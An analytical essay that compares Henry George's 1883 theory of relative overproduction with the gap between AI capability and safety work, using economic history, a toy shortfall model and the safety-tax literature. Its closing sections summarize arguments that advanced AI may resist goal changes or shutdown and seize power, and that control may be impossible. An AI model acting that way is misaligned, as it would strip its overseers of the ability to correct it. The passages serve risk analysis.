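# Is AI safety research falling behind AI capabilities? Henry George's relative overproduction as a test

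## Henry George's argument about overproduction

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety often worry that their work is falling behind the systems they study. *Safety work* is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what people intend, cause no serious harm, resist misuse, and remain open to human understanding and correction. *Capability progress* is growth in what AI systems can do, whether it comes from better methods, more training, or more *compute* (the computing power that developers use to train, study and run the systems). The gap between the two matters most at the *frontier*, which means the most capable systems at a given time and the companies that build them. In late 2026 the leading companies were debating in public whether to slow capability progress so that safety work could catch up. Anyone who talks of catching up assumes that there is a right proportion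 between the two, but a wrong proportion could mean either too much capability progress or too little safety work.

Nineteenth-century economists argued over a question of the same form about ordinary goods. Henry George (1839–1897), an American journalist and self-taught economist who had worked as a sailor and a printer, gave one of the clearest short answers. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he examined why want grew along with wealth. The book was read far more widely than most works of economics. In 1905 his son estimated that more than two million copies had been printed, and called the estimate conservative. George returned to one part of the subject in a ten-page article for the *North American Review* in December 1883. The article deals with coal, shoes and building lots, so any use of it for AI is an analogy. In the same year, George also complained of a lag that sounds more like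 the modern one. In *Social Problems*, he wrote, "Natural science strides forward, but political science lags," and compared the new industrial powers to an ocean steamer's engines in a sailing ship, which would tear her to pieces. His account of overproduction does not build on that remark, but deals with goods and what they exchange for.

### The complaint and the reply

Many mills and men stood idle in 1883, though business was not especially bad. According to George's *Overproduction* (1883), the popular explanation was that the country had produced too much. People thought machinery had made workers so productive that there was no longer enough work to go round, and that society should ration what remained. Workmen protested against goods made by convicts, manufacturers cut output, and Congress kept up a tariff to stop foreigners from taking work from Americans. George thought all of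 them had mistaken work for the things it produces. A housewife, for example, does not want grease on her kitchen floor so that she can have the job of cleaning it up.

If the country really suffered from too much wealth, George argued, destroying wealth would cure it. He meant this to show that the claim was absurd. Then he raised the best evidence against his own view. The Civil War destroyed more American wealth than any event before it, yet the war years were busy and prosperous. Some people explained this as borrowing from the future. George answered that nobody can eat today the egg that a hen will lay tomorrow. The ships that sank and the powder that armies fired already existed, and the country owed foreigners less at the end of the war than at the beginning. The extra goods must have come from people and equipment that stood idle in peacetime. He concluded that the country normally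 produced far less than it could, and that its peacetime trouble was underproduction.

That refutes the idea that there was too much wealth, but it does not explain what put the idle forces to work. Taxes and tariffs were higher during the war than before it, and George goes on to blame taxes, among other things, for holding production down. The government was also buying on an enormous scale. Other writers had stressed this, and George had mentioned it in his earlier book, but the 1883 article gives it no role. That omission is the weak spot in his theory of depressions.

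George's main claim is that *absolute* overproduction, more of everything than anyone wants, cannot happen while people are in want, as a great many were in 1883, but *relative* overproduction, too much of one good in proportion to others, can and does. People satisfy their stronger wants first. A man may want a pair of shoes and a dozen pocket handkerchiefs, but he wants the shoes more, so their price determines whether he can afford the handkerchiefs. If he has five dollars, he can buy handkerchiefs when shoes cost three dollars but not when they cost five. A rise in the price of shoes can therefore leave a handkerchief maker with a glut.

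George defined relative overproduction by the terms of exchange, since nearly everyone in an industrial economy produces in order to exchange. A good is relatively overproduced when producers have made so much of it, compared with other goods, that the whole quantity cannot be exchanged for enough of them to give the labor and capital that produced it their usual returns. A good that sells at a loss meets this definition even if all of it sells and everyone still wants more.

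A little notation helps here, though George used none. Let $Q_A$ be the quantity of a good, $Q_B$ the quantity of other goods that buyers offer for all of it, and $c$ the quantity of other goods that each unit must fetch to cover its cost with the usual return. Producers have relatively overproduced the good when

$$\frac{Q_B}{Q_A} < c.$$

Suppose a watch must fetch 10 bushels of wheat to cover its cost. If watchmakers make 100 watches and farmers offer 1,000 bushels for them, each watch fetches the 10 bushels it needs. If the watchmakers make 125 watches and the farmers still offer 1,000 bushels, each watch fetches 8 and sells at a loss. Each watch also fetches 8 if the watchmakers make only 100 but a bad harvest cuts the farmers' offer to 800 bushels. A watchmaker who looked only at his own takings could not tell which had happened.

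George used watches for the same purpose in *Social Problems*, and drew two conclusions. The output of watches can grow without limit, as long as people still want watches and other production grows enough to pay for them (200 watches against 2,000 bushels is no glut). Watchmakers can also overproduce while cutting their output, if other production falls faster (90 watches against 720 bushels leaves each watch worth 8 bushels). A pair of scales tips the same way whether someone adds a weight to one pan or takes one from the other. Similarly, excess on one side is shortage on the other, and the ratio alone doesn't show which side changed.

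### Coal in both directions

By itself, the distinction would not be very useful, because anyone could describe any imbalance in whichever way suited them. George thought one could do better by looking beyond the two goods to production as a whole, and he used coal to show how.

Suppose first that a discovery or an improvement raises the output of coal out of proportion to everything else. Coal producers cannot sell it all at the old price, so the price falls. Households can burn more coal or spend what they save on something else. Every industry that uses coal now has lower costs and can produce more. As those industries expand, coal producers have more goods to exchange their coal for, and coal and other goods return to balance with more of everything being produced.

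The effects are different if something restricts the output of coal. *Social Problems* gives an example that readers in 1883 would have recognized, in which syndicates of coal operators stopped production to raise the price. When the price rises, consumers must use less coal or less of something else. Miners and carriers lose their jobs and buy less, so the trades that supplied them sell less. Industries that burn coal face higher costs and cut back. Supply and demand return to balance here too, but with less of everything produced and consumed.

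Both halves rest on a principle that older economists had made standard. In trade, goods ultimately exchange for goods, and money only measures and carries the value, so whoever brings more of one good to market adds to the demand for others. George's clearest case was the harvest. Trade is brisk everywhere after a bumper crop, though low prices may leave farmers no better off, while a poor crop brings hard times to the community at large, though high prices may compensate the farmers. He applied the same reasoning to machines. An invention that puts workers in one trade out of work also raises the demand for labor elsewhere, which helps them find new jobs. A check on production that puts the same number out of work lowers that demand, leaving them to compete for fewer jobs.

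George concluded that one can infer the cause from the symptoms. If growth in one branch of production had upset the balance, other branches should be expanding and the disturbance should soon pass. If a check on one branch had upset it, the slowdown should spread from trade to trade and last. He saw lower wages, profits, and interest, slow trade, and idle men willing to work. Because the decline was general, he reasoned that it must have started with something that held production back, the opposite of the New York *Herald*'s complaint that the country was producing too much.

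George is clearly right that looking at total output, and not just the price of coal, helps show which side of the exchange changed. But his claim that the damage persists in the second case depends on selective counting. He counted the wages that miners lose when the operators cut production, but not the higher price that the operators collect on the coal they still sell, and operators spend money too. The community has certainly lost the missing coal and whatever people would have made with it, but that real loss is smaller than a paralysis spreading through every trade. In the case of growth, he assumed that households spend what they save on coal. If they hold on to the money, the stimulus stops there. The most serious problem is that the test allows for only two causes. If a third cause also brings everything down at once, the test will misclassify it as a check on production.

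### Taxes, land and freedom

George identified several checks on production. Tariffs hampered exchange, which he counted as part of production. Federal taxes on whisky and tobacco discouraged their manufacture and led to monopolies. Railroads charged more for some short hauls than for longer ones, which worked like a private customs duty. States and cities taxed buildings and improvements, even though they taxed dogs specifically to reduce their number.

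George thought the greatest check on production was the price of land. All production is labor applied to land in some form, so whatever people must pay for access to land hinders production. He pointed to Manhattan, where families lived in one, two or three rooms while more than 58,000 lots stood vacant. The demand for housing was clear, but a man who wanted to build first had to pay between $5,000 and $75,000 for a lot, and the city would then tax him on the house. Owners could leave land idle and wait for its price to rise, and the more people needed the land, the more it cost.

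George thought land mattered more than the tariff because a community of farmers could support itself, while one of only tailors and printers would starve. If land were open to them, men who lost their places in a glutted trade could always turn to farming or mining, and any relative overproduction would be "trivial and temporary". *Progress and Poverty* gives the fuller argument in a chapter called *The Primary Cause of Recurring Paroxysms of Industrial Depression*. In a growing country, people expect land prices to rise, and speculation pushes them so high that labor and capital can no longer earn their usual returns by using the land. Production then stops, which reduces demand in other industries and spreads the stoppage. The depression ends when speculative rents collapse, rising productivity catches up with them, or workers and investors accept lower returns. George thought some mixture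 of these was most likely.

George's evidence was mainly that land prices soared in each boom and a slump followed. This timing is suggestive, but it also fits the view that a collapse of credit causes the slump, because land booms of the period ran on borrowed money. George partly conceded this in the chapter. He granted that violent swings in commercial credit, and currencies that shrink when people most need them, play an important part in hard times, but he insisted that land speculation comes first.

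George therefore proposed that governments stop taxing production, exchange and savings, and tax the value of land instead. That would remove the penalty on producing and make it expensive to hold land idle.

George rejected the two obvious alternatives. The first was to cut production of whatever seemed to be in excess. His own reasoning implies that this can restore the proportion, since equilibrium does return after a cut in coal, but it returns on a smaller scale, and he thought the process spread suffering along the way. Anyone who proposes to slow AI development has to answer that objection or show that it is irrelevant. The second was to have government direct industry, which he attributed to "some of the socialists". He believed that supply and demand, left free, would set the proportions between branches of industry far faster and more accurately than any human intellect could. He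 did accept some state control, and at the end of the article he was willing to put railroads and telegraphs under public administration once tax reform had cleaned up politics. But his confidence in freedom depends on prices that reflect how much of each good people want, so it has little bearing on a good that has no working market, and safety work may well be such a good.

### Whether there can be too much of everything

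George named no predecessor for the claim that general overproduction is impossible, but it was eighty years old when he wrote. The classic statement, known as Say's law, is by the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (first published in 1803). Say imagined a tradesman who insists that he wants money for his woollens and has no use for other people's products. Say answered that the tradesman's customers can get money only by selling something they have made, and that the tradesman will use it to buy materials or food. On this view, money is like a public carriage that sets down one passenger and takes up the next. France in Say's day bought and sold five or six times as many goods as it had under Charles VI, around 1400, and Say thought this was possible only because the French produced that many more goods to exchange.

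Say made George's two-sided point earlier, when he explained why there are gluts if production creates its own market. He argued that a good becomes superabundant because its makers have produced too much of it, or because the makers of other goods have produced too little. He also used the argument from good and bad harvests. Like George, he appealed to freedom, arguing that while one good sells at a loss another must be earning unusual profits, which draw producers towards it, so that only a convulsion or the folly of a government could keep the imbalance going. The distinction usually traced to George in this history is therefore largely Say's. George's own contributions seem to be the use of general prosperity as a test of cause, and the theory about land.

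John Stuart Mill gave the argument its most careful form in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He wrote that "too little demand" might mean that people lack the means to buy or that they lack the desire. Mill argued that they cannot all lack the means, because people pay for goods with other goods. If a country's productive power doubled, everyone would bring twice as much to market and could buy twice as much. Some goods would be in surplus, since people with doubled incomes do not want exactly twice as much of each thing, and producers would have to shift to making other goods.

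Mill took the lack of desire more seriously. The only people who still want things might be unable to buy them. He replied that people who had all they wished for would stop working to get more, so their continued production shows that they still want something. He imagined a foreigner arriving in a community whose members have everything they desire. The foreigner makes watches that nobody needs, but he does so because he wants something himself, perhaps food, which he could have grown instead. Mill called production in such a case "not excessive, but merely ill assorted". Even when rich people save out of sheer habit, their savings pay workers, who have plenty of wants. If at some distant date the workers too had enough, they would take their gains as shorter hours, and there would be too little labor to produce a surplus.

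George's argument is a shorter version of this. He inferred from unmet desires that there could be no general excess. Unmet desires alone don't establish this, because a hungry man with no money wants bread but can't buy it, and the baker's loaves may still go unsold. George knew that desire differs from demand (*Social Problems* states that demand involves purchasing power), and he relied on the principle that supply is demand to connect the two. His conclusion about depressions therefore depends on that principle.

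The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), thought the principle plainly false. He pointed out that a great many goods are exchanged directly for labor, not for other goods. If landlords and capitalists all decide to live frugally and invest their savings, they dismiss their servants, who find work making goods. More goods then come to market, but the number of workers is unchanged and the rich are buying less. Goods of every kind fall in value compared with labor, profits shrink, and producers cut back. This glut is general because it doesn't depend on one good becoming cheaper relative to another. Malthus added that his opponents assumed people always prefer more luxuries to more leisure. A farmer who can earn his usual comforts in less time may simply stop work early instead of earning more to buy velvet and lace.

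Malthus also seized on a concession by David Ricardo, the leading theorist on the other side. Ricardo had granted that if everyone gave up luxuries and cared only to accumulate, there might be a "universal glut" of necessaries, but he said this did not affect the general principle. Malthus thought it refuted the principle. He later cited the slump of the mid-1820s, when the cotton, woollen, linen and silk trades all sold below cost. Say's reasoning implied that a comparable group of goods should have risen above cost, but Malthus knew of none.

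A follower of Say can fairly answer that Malthus had only found another disproportion, this time between goods and labor. The dispute depends on what "everything" means in the claim that not everything can be in excess. The claim is true by arithmetic if "everything" includes all that people exchange. But all *goods* could still be in excess relative to something that is not a good, such as labor (Malthus's example), leisure, or money.

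Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi, a Swiss contemporary, objected from the final consumer's point of view. Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist theorist, quoted his best example in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). Booksellers from all over Germany travel to the Leipzig fair, each with four or five titles of his own and forty or fifty dozen copies of each. They swap books, and each goes home with two hundred dozen, as many as he brought, but in two hundred different titles. By the rule that supply is demand, every book has found its market. Yet no reader has bought anything, and the publishers could repeat the exchange every year while their shelves filled up. Luxemburg also recorded that in England, where Sismondi watched competition drive output up and periodically ruin manufacturers, he believed he had seen production grow while people's enjoyments shrank.

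Say argued that English goods glutted the market in Brazil because Brazil produced too little to pay for them, and because English duties kept out what it did produce. He knew of a fine collection of natural history specimens that nobody could bring from Brazil to England because of the duty. His explanation is plausible, and George later argued the same way, attributing every apparent glut to a restriction somewhere else. But this argument can be made about any glut, because somebody somewhere is always producing less than he might. It therefore needs independent evidence that the restriction caused the glut.

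### What money changes

Mill had already found the gap in the doctrine he was defending. *Of the Influence of Consumption on Production*, an essay he wrote around 1830 and published in 1844, points out that the argument that every seller is a buyer assumes barter, in which each person sells and buys in a single act. Money is useful because it separates the two, so a man can sell today and buy a year from now. Nearly everyone can therefore be anxious to sell while putting off buying, and goods of all kinds then sit unsold or go for very little. Mill wrote that nobody who understood the point would deny that general excess in this sense is possible, and that it was "of no uncommon occurrence".

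The bookkeeping is easy to set out in modern notation. For each good $i$, let $E_i$ be the value of what people offer for sale minus the value of what people want to buy, and let $E_M$ be the same quantity for money. Nobody can plan to acquire something without planning to give up something of equal value, so over the whole economy

$$E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n + E_M = 0.$$

Under barter the last term drops out, so the excesses of the goods must sum to zero. If sellers offer too much of one good, they must offer too little of another. This is Say's result, and it holds exactly. With money, the excesses of the goods sum to $-E_M$, which is positive whenever people as a whole want to build up their holdings of money. Every good can then be in excess at once.

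Mill thought the concession harmless for two reasons. First, the excess is of goods relative to money, so it could equally be called a shortage of money; goods cannot all fall in value relative to one another. Second, the excess must be temporary, because people who have sold will eventually buy. In the *Principles* he described a commercial crisis this way. Credit collapses, everybody wants cash, and hardly anyone is left to buy. He wrote that the cure is to restore confidence, not to produce less.

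A century after Say and Ricardo, the English economist John Maynard Keynes reopened the question in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He objected to the older school's tacit assumptions, which he thought almost never hold, rather than to its logic. He argued that supply creates its own demand only under a special assumption about how total spending moves with total output. Employers hire workers as long as they expect the workers' output to cover their cost. If the public tries to save more and firms see no reason to invest more, sales fall short of expectations, firms dismiss workers, and incomes drop until people can no longer afford the extra saving. The economy can settle there with many people still out of work. Keynes wrote in his preface that in an economy that uses money, changing views about the future can alter the amount of employment as well as its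 kind.

So Keynes disagreed with Mill mainly about whether the problem corrects itself. His view also adds a point missing from George's treatment of the Civil War, that a government buying enormous quantities of goods can put idle people to work even if no taxes are removed and no land comes onto the market. Most macroeconomists now accept that spending across a whole economy can fall short for a time, and argue about how long and why. The older view still has defenders, and Liberty Matters' *Mill's Defence of Say's Law and Refutation of Keynes* (2015) treats Mill's chapter in the *Principles* as the best statement of it. Since that chapter allows for a general excess of goods over money during a crisis, the two camps disagree less about what is possible than the title suggests.

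### Crises from disproportion alone

Another tradition kept the idea that only proportions matter and used it to explain why slumps recur. Its founder, Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, was an economist in the Russian Empire who studied the English trade crises of the nineteenth century. *Studies on the theory and the history of business crises in England* (2000) contains two chapters of his book, translated into English from the 1901 German edition. *An Empirical Analysis of the Disproportionality Theory of Crisis* (2025) credits him with being the first to explain the business cycle using Karl Marx's tables of how the branches of an economy supply one another.

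Marx's simplest table has two departments, one that makes means of production (machines and materials) and one that makes consumer goods. In his figures, the first department produces 6,000 units of value a year, of which 4,000 replaces the machines and materials it used up and 2,000 is income for its workers and owners. The second produces 3,000, of which 2,000 replaces what it used up and 1,000 is income. The first department uses 4,000 of its own product and must sell the other 2,000 to the second, which needs exactly that much. The second sells 1,000 to its own workers and owners and 2,000 to those of the first, so all the output is sold. If the makers of consumer goods decide to replace only 1,800, then 200 units of machines and materials go unsold, incomes in the first department fall, and its workers and owners buy fewer consumer goods.

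Tugan-Baranovsky concluded that growth could go on indefinitely if the branches of production kept the right proportions. He accepted the surprising corollary that total consumption can fall while total demand for goods rises, as long as firms buy enough machines, including machines for making machines. Luxemburg quoted this claim in order to attack it. It is close to the most extreme form of Say's law. Nikolai Bukharin (1925) took a more moderate position in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. He argued that crises do come from disturbed proportions between branches, but that the level of consumption is one of those proportions. His view seems better, since people generally build machines because they expect someone will eventually buy what the machines produce.

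These writers agreed with George that overproduction is relative, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its source. Bukharin argued that capitalist production regularly and inevitably throws its branches out of proportion, while George thought a free market keeps them in proportion and only taxes, monopolies and land prices disrupt it. Their agreement that an imbalance is relative therefore does not show whether it will correct itself.

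George's definition of relative overproduction does not depend on his point about money. One good can be in excess compared with others under barter, under sound money or during a panic, and the excess is always also a shortage of the others. His claim about absolute overproduction, taken literally, does not depend on money either, because people did not have more of everything than they wanted in 1883, do not today, and would not even in a severe depression. These two parts of the article are the ones that matter for an imbalance between two particular kinds of output, such as AI capabilities and safety.

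Accounting for money undermines George's step from unmet wants to the absence of a general glut, and with it his test of cause as he applied it to 1883. A check on production would lower wages and profits, slow trade and leave men idle, but so would a general rush for cash. George's coal example implies that prices can help tell the two causes apart, though he did not use them that way. A check on coal production raises the price of coal, while a shortage of money lowers nearly all prices. American prices fell over most of the period from 1873 to 1896. Better machinery explains some of that fall, but falling prices are hardly what we would expect if the main trouble was restricted supply.

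## Applying the distinction to AI

Nobody seems to have applied George's distinction to AI before, so the comparison below has no backing from economists or AI researchers. It is useful only if the parts of the two cases match well enough.

The two goods are capability and safety work, and people want them together. Someone who wants an AI system to keep a company's accounts wants it to do the accounting well without losing the money, leaking the records or helping a thief. Developers can therefore produce too much capability for the safety work that exists, even if the world would like AI to be far more capable than it is. George likewise thought watchmakers could glut the market while plenty of people still wanted watches.

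Proportion needs a new definition for AI. George relied on exchange to determine it, but nobody trades capability for safety work. In a car, engineering determines the proportion between engine and brakes, since a heavier and faster car needs stronger brakes. The corresponding quantity for AI is *required safety work*, the amount of safety work that would keep the risk from systems at a given capability level below some stated limit. Developers have relatively overproduced capability when people have done less safety work than required. The *shortfall* is the difference between the required safety work and the safety work done.

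### Where the analogy fails

George's coal market rebalances because the price of coal changes and every buyer notices. No such price rises when safety work runs short, so a developer who skips a test pays nothing extra that day. Safety researchers' salaries may rise, but that happens when companies decide to hire, which may not be when the danger is greatest.

Reputation may be the nearest thing to a price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He compares these "market-like forces" to Adam Smith's invisible hand. This is plausible, though it is an executive's account of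 his own company's influence. Even if he is right, recruits can only reward what they can see and admire, so a company gains no reputation for solving a problem that nobody has noticed. Amodei also grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom.

The second failure is that the producer may not bear the losses from overproduction. George's test is whether producers still earn the usual return. It relies on the fact that a man who digs too much coal loses his own money, so he has a reason to dig less. But an AI company can overproduce capability and still earn an excellent return on a system that has had too little safety work, because most of the people a serious accident or attack would harm are neither its owners nor its customers.

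Third, AI capability without matching safety work can do damage as soon as someone uses it, whereas surplus coal lies in a heap until somebody burns it. George could be relaxed about an imbalance that came from growth because he expected the rest of industry to catch up and nothing terrible to happen in the meantime. With AI, people disagree about whether something terrible will happen before safety research catches up.

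Three philosophers have pushed this point to an uncomfortable conclusion. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that some safety work may be worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. Giving her the chalk is a mistake, since a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up kills her. The argument for AI has the same steps:

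1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point (they suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths).
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.

Safety work therefore makes the expected outcome worse. This never happens with George's goods, because a little more of the scarce good always helps.

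The authors think the conclusion is hard to escape, though not obviously true. One reply is to limit the damage that a failure can do, like putting something soft under the cliff. Another is to deny that failure is certain, which requires safety to improve faster than danger grows, or in other words, safety work to keep up with required safety work. The argument also assumes that developers will keep increasing capability, as the climber keeps climbing. If they could hold capability where it is, more safety work would simply make a failure less likely. The argument therefore seems strongest against work that makes a system just reliable enough for its developers to build a more powerful one or to trust it with something more dangerous. Such work probably shouldn't be counted as safety work.

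The last failure is that some work counts as both safety and capabilities work. Cappelen and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who wrote that safety and general capabilities are often "hard to disentangle". The standard example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for two decades, describes this as the most important alignment technique in today's systems. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or help them do harm, and it also provides much of what makes the chatbot worth paying for. George's example has no such overlap, because coal and shoes are separate goods. A company that doubles this kind of work does more safety work but also ends up with a more capable product, which needs more safety work.

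### Measuring the shortfall

Let $C$ be the capability level of the most advanced systems, $S$ the safety work that people have done, and $R$ the required safety work. A simple way to let the requirement grow with capability is

$$R = kC^{a},$$

where $k$ sets the scale and $a$ says how steeply the requirement rises. If $a = 1$, doubling capability doubles the safety work it needs. If $a = 2$, doubling capability quadruples it. The shortfall is $R - S$, and relative overproduction exists whenever it is positive. Economic models offer some reasons to expect one value of $a$ over another, but the consequences are easier to see with invented numbers.

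Suppose capability doubles every year and $a = 1.5$, so required safety work grows each year by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.83. Actual safety work grows 2.5-fold every year, faster than capability. Required and actual safety work both start at 100.

| Year | Capability | Required safety work | Safety work done | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 283 | 250 | 88% |
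| 2 | 4 | 800 | 625 | 78% |
| 3 | 8 | 2,263 | 1,563 | 69% |

After three years, safety work covers only 69% of what the systems need, even though it has grown nearly sixteenfold and capability has grown eightfold. Someone comparing the two growth rates would have concluded that safety was pulling ahead.

With $a = 0.5$ the result reverses. Required safety work multiplies by only about 1.41 a year, so safety work that multiplies by 1.5 keeps up, even though capability grows faster than either. After three years the requirement is 283 and the safety work is 338. In general, if capability multiplies by $g$ every year, safety work has to multiply by at least $g^{a}$ to stay in balance.

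People can describe the same imbalance as too much capability or too little safety work, as George would have expected. In the third year of the first example, there are 1,563 units of safety work, enough for a capability level of 6.25, but the actual level is 8. Developers could restore the balance with 45% more safety work or 22% less capability. Since capability doubles every year, it passed 6.25 a little over four months earlier. If it had stopped there, safety work would have caught up by the end of the third year. The choice of measure matters because the same gap can sound large as a quantity of research but small as a delay.

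The formula also shows why no fixed ratio of spending can define balance. Dividing required safety work by capability gives

$$\frac{R}{C} = kC^{a-1},$$

which stays constant only if $a = 1$. In the first example it rises from 100 to 283 in three years. With $a = 0.5$ it falls from 100 to 35. Suppose we measure capability by what developers spend to reach it. A company that promised to spend a fifth as much on safety as on capability, and kept the promise, might then be doing too much at one level and far too little at a later one.

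The supposition about spending matters because the value of $a$ depends on how we measure capability. If we measured it by the square of $C$, the exponent would drop from 1.5 to 0.75, even though the systems and their dangers would be the same. So a claim that safety gets harder "faster than capability grows" means little until we know how capability is measured. Comparing $R$ with $S$ avoids this problem, but the required safety work depends on the limit we set on risk. Two people who agree about every fact can therefore still disagree about whether capability is overproduced, because one of them tolerates more risk.

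$S$ is also partly a fiction. It should count only work that reduces risk, so a thousand hours on a method that turns out not to work add nothing. One kind of safety work also can't always replace another. For example, excellent filters against requests for weapons designs don't help much with a system that deletes its owner's files. $S$ can therefore look adequate while an essential kind of work is missing.

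### The safety tax

The *safety tax*, an existing idea in AI safety, comes close to required safety work. It is the extra cost of making a system safe, on top of the cost of making it capable. People often talk about the tax as a flat rate, but they also talk about "solving" AI safety, as though the cost would one day end. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt accounted for both ideas by letting the tax vary with the capability level of a dangerous technology.

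He calls some problems once-and-done. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, they could send any number of messages reliably over noisy lines with a little overhead. The safety work required for such a problem grows until someone finds the solution, then levels off. Other problems are ongoing. His example is computer security, where new infrastructure keeps giving attackers new ways in, so the required work keeps growing. Most real problems seem to mix the two. Even error-correcting codes add overhead to every message, and individual security holes can often be fixed completely.

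The formula $R = kC^{a}$ is best read as a description of one stretch of the curve, because a single exponent can't represent a curve that climbs and then goes flat. The value of $a$ might be well above 1 before a discovery and close to 0 after it, so it is dangerous to estimate $a$ from past experience and apply it to much more capable systems.

Cotton-Barratt measures both capability and safety by the work that goes into them, in dollars or researcher-months, so the tax becomes the ratio of total safety work to total capability work. On a graph where each step along either axis is a tenfold increase, every constant tax rate is a line at 45 degrees. If a technology stays below the 10% line, people could keep it safe by always doing a tenth as much work on safety as on capability. The formula above would be a straight line with slope $a$ on the same graph, so it crosses the lines of constant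 tax unless $a$ is 1.

He lists four things that make a tax hard to pay, in what he guesses is their order of importance: how high it peaks, how suddenly it rises, how long the peak lasts, and what rate remains in the long run. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be easy enough to pay. One that reaches a thousand times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination. If capability jumps, nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while afterwards, even if the average rate is modest.

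He expects the peak to come somewhere in the middle, because weak technology can't do much harm and mature technology needs only the safety measures that earlier research produced, not more research. For AI, he puts the peak at the point where systems are mildly to moderately more intelligent than people. This is a judgment about technology nobody has built, but a rise followed by a fall is a reasonable pattern to expect. It implies that a low safety tax today would be weak evidence about the tax a few steps later. He also thinks AI is unusual because particular advances may change the tradeoff itself, for instance if AI systems become good at safety research before they become good at capability research.

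Safety is a matter of degree, so the full picture has many curves, one for each level of risk that people might accept. When engineers understand a technology well, the curves lie close together, and a little extra redundancy adds a lot of safety. Cotton-Barratt thinks they may lie far apart for AI, because we have little idea how hard the problem is. Enough spending for an easy problem might be a small fraction of what a hard one needs. He acknowledges that the picture is incomplete, because neither capability nor safety is really a single number, and some safety work can't begin until systems reach a certain level, however much money is available earlier.

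Whether developers pay the tax is a separate question. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents a formal model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and safety can cost more as performance rises. How developers respond to cheaper compute depends critically on how fast that cost rises. This rate plays a role similar to that of $a$ above, but it affects what developers choose to do as well as what they need to do.

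Ozzie Gooen, in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), responds to the standard objection that a company paying a large safety tax will lose business to one that doesn't. He points out that the objection assumes the tax applies to everything the AI does. If catastrophic risk comes from fewer than 1% of tasks, developers could reserve expensive, very safe systems for those. As an invented example, a method that makes a task ten times as expensive raises the average cost by only 9% if it applies to one task in a hundred. This would make required safety work much more affordable. But developers would need to know beforehand which tasks are dangerous, and that gets harder as systems take on long jobs whose steps nobody has listed in advance.

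### Whether any capability is too much in itself

By the test so far, any amount of capability is acceptable if enough safety work goes with it. George's argument that nothing can be absolutely overproduced while people are in want doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns whether people want a good, not what the good does to others. Something that does more harm than good can be in excess regardless of what else is produced. George wrote that whisky and tobacco are wealth "from the economic stand-point" as truly as bread and cheese, whatever one thinks of their use. By that standard, a program that breaks into banks is also wealth if somebody will pay for it. Yet the taxes he mentioned on dogs and liquor saloons imply that there can be too many of them, and he doesn't ask in proportion to what.

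In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will ever find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. The danger of many such recipes depends on what else exists. A deadly germ is harmless to a population that is already immune, and long-range missiles pose a different threat if an effective shield comes first. Safety work done in the right order can deal with these recipes, so they fall under relative overproduction. But Nielsen also considers the extreme case of *dominant* recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against under any circumstances. He thinks a cheap way to make a black hole on Earth is logically possible but implausible, and takes self-replicating machines more seriously. The only protection against a dominant recipe might be not to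 develop the science that leads to it. He adds that making AI perfectly obedient wouldn't help, since it could then give the recipe to any user who asked.

Absolute excess could also arise if, beyond some capability level, no amount of safety work were enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and in a later magazine article he and a co-author say that one can demonstrate that the control problem has no solution. The argument is that control would require people to explain an AI's choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. People can't do this reliably even for present systems, and they couldn't predict the specific actions of a far more intelligent one even if they knew its goals.

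The word "fully" is a problem because required safety work is whatever keeps risk under a limit, and that may not take complete prediction. Nobody can predict the moves of a leading chess program, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. If an AI's goals were reliably good, being unpredictable might not make its actions any worse. If the limit were zero risk, cars and kitchen knives would also require infinite safety work.

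Cappelen and colleagues have a better argument for a ceiling. Safety measures depend on people and devices that sometimes fail, such as programmers, regulators and off switches, so the chance of failure may have a minimum, while the damage a failure can do may have no limit. Suppose nobody can get the chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000 a year, and society accepts at most 100 expected deaths a year from this source. Then a system that could kill more than a million people in one failure can't be made acceptably safe. The numbers are made up, but the argument holds if that minimum exists, which is less clear. Several independent safeguards can make the chance of a disaster tiny, because all of them would have to fail. But they aren't independent if they all rely on the same person or the same mistaken theory, which is a real worry with systems that people don't understand.

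Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, made the best-known case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The case is about *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. In the book's central sentence, quoted in a Lawfare review, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI explains the reasoning more fully.

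An AI that can finish long and difficult projects has to be good at getting around obstacles, and for almost any goal, people who might change the goal or switch the AI off are obstacles. Developers can't simply write in a goal that avoids this, because they train the system's behavior without knowing what drives produce it. Evolution in effect trained people to leave descendants, but people also ended up with other drives, such as a taste for junk food. Developers can't cut out a dangerous part either, because the same machinery makes the system both useful and dangerous. We learn little from testing a system that has no real chance to seize power about how it would act if it had one, and if it did seize power, nobody would survive to repeat the test.

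According to MIRI, more money would not be enough. A well-funded crash program would need leaders who could tell a real solution from a merely plausible one. MIRI thinks that very few people can do this and that many have strong reasons to oversell their own ideas. It also thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers.

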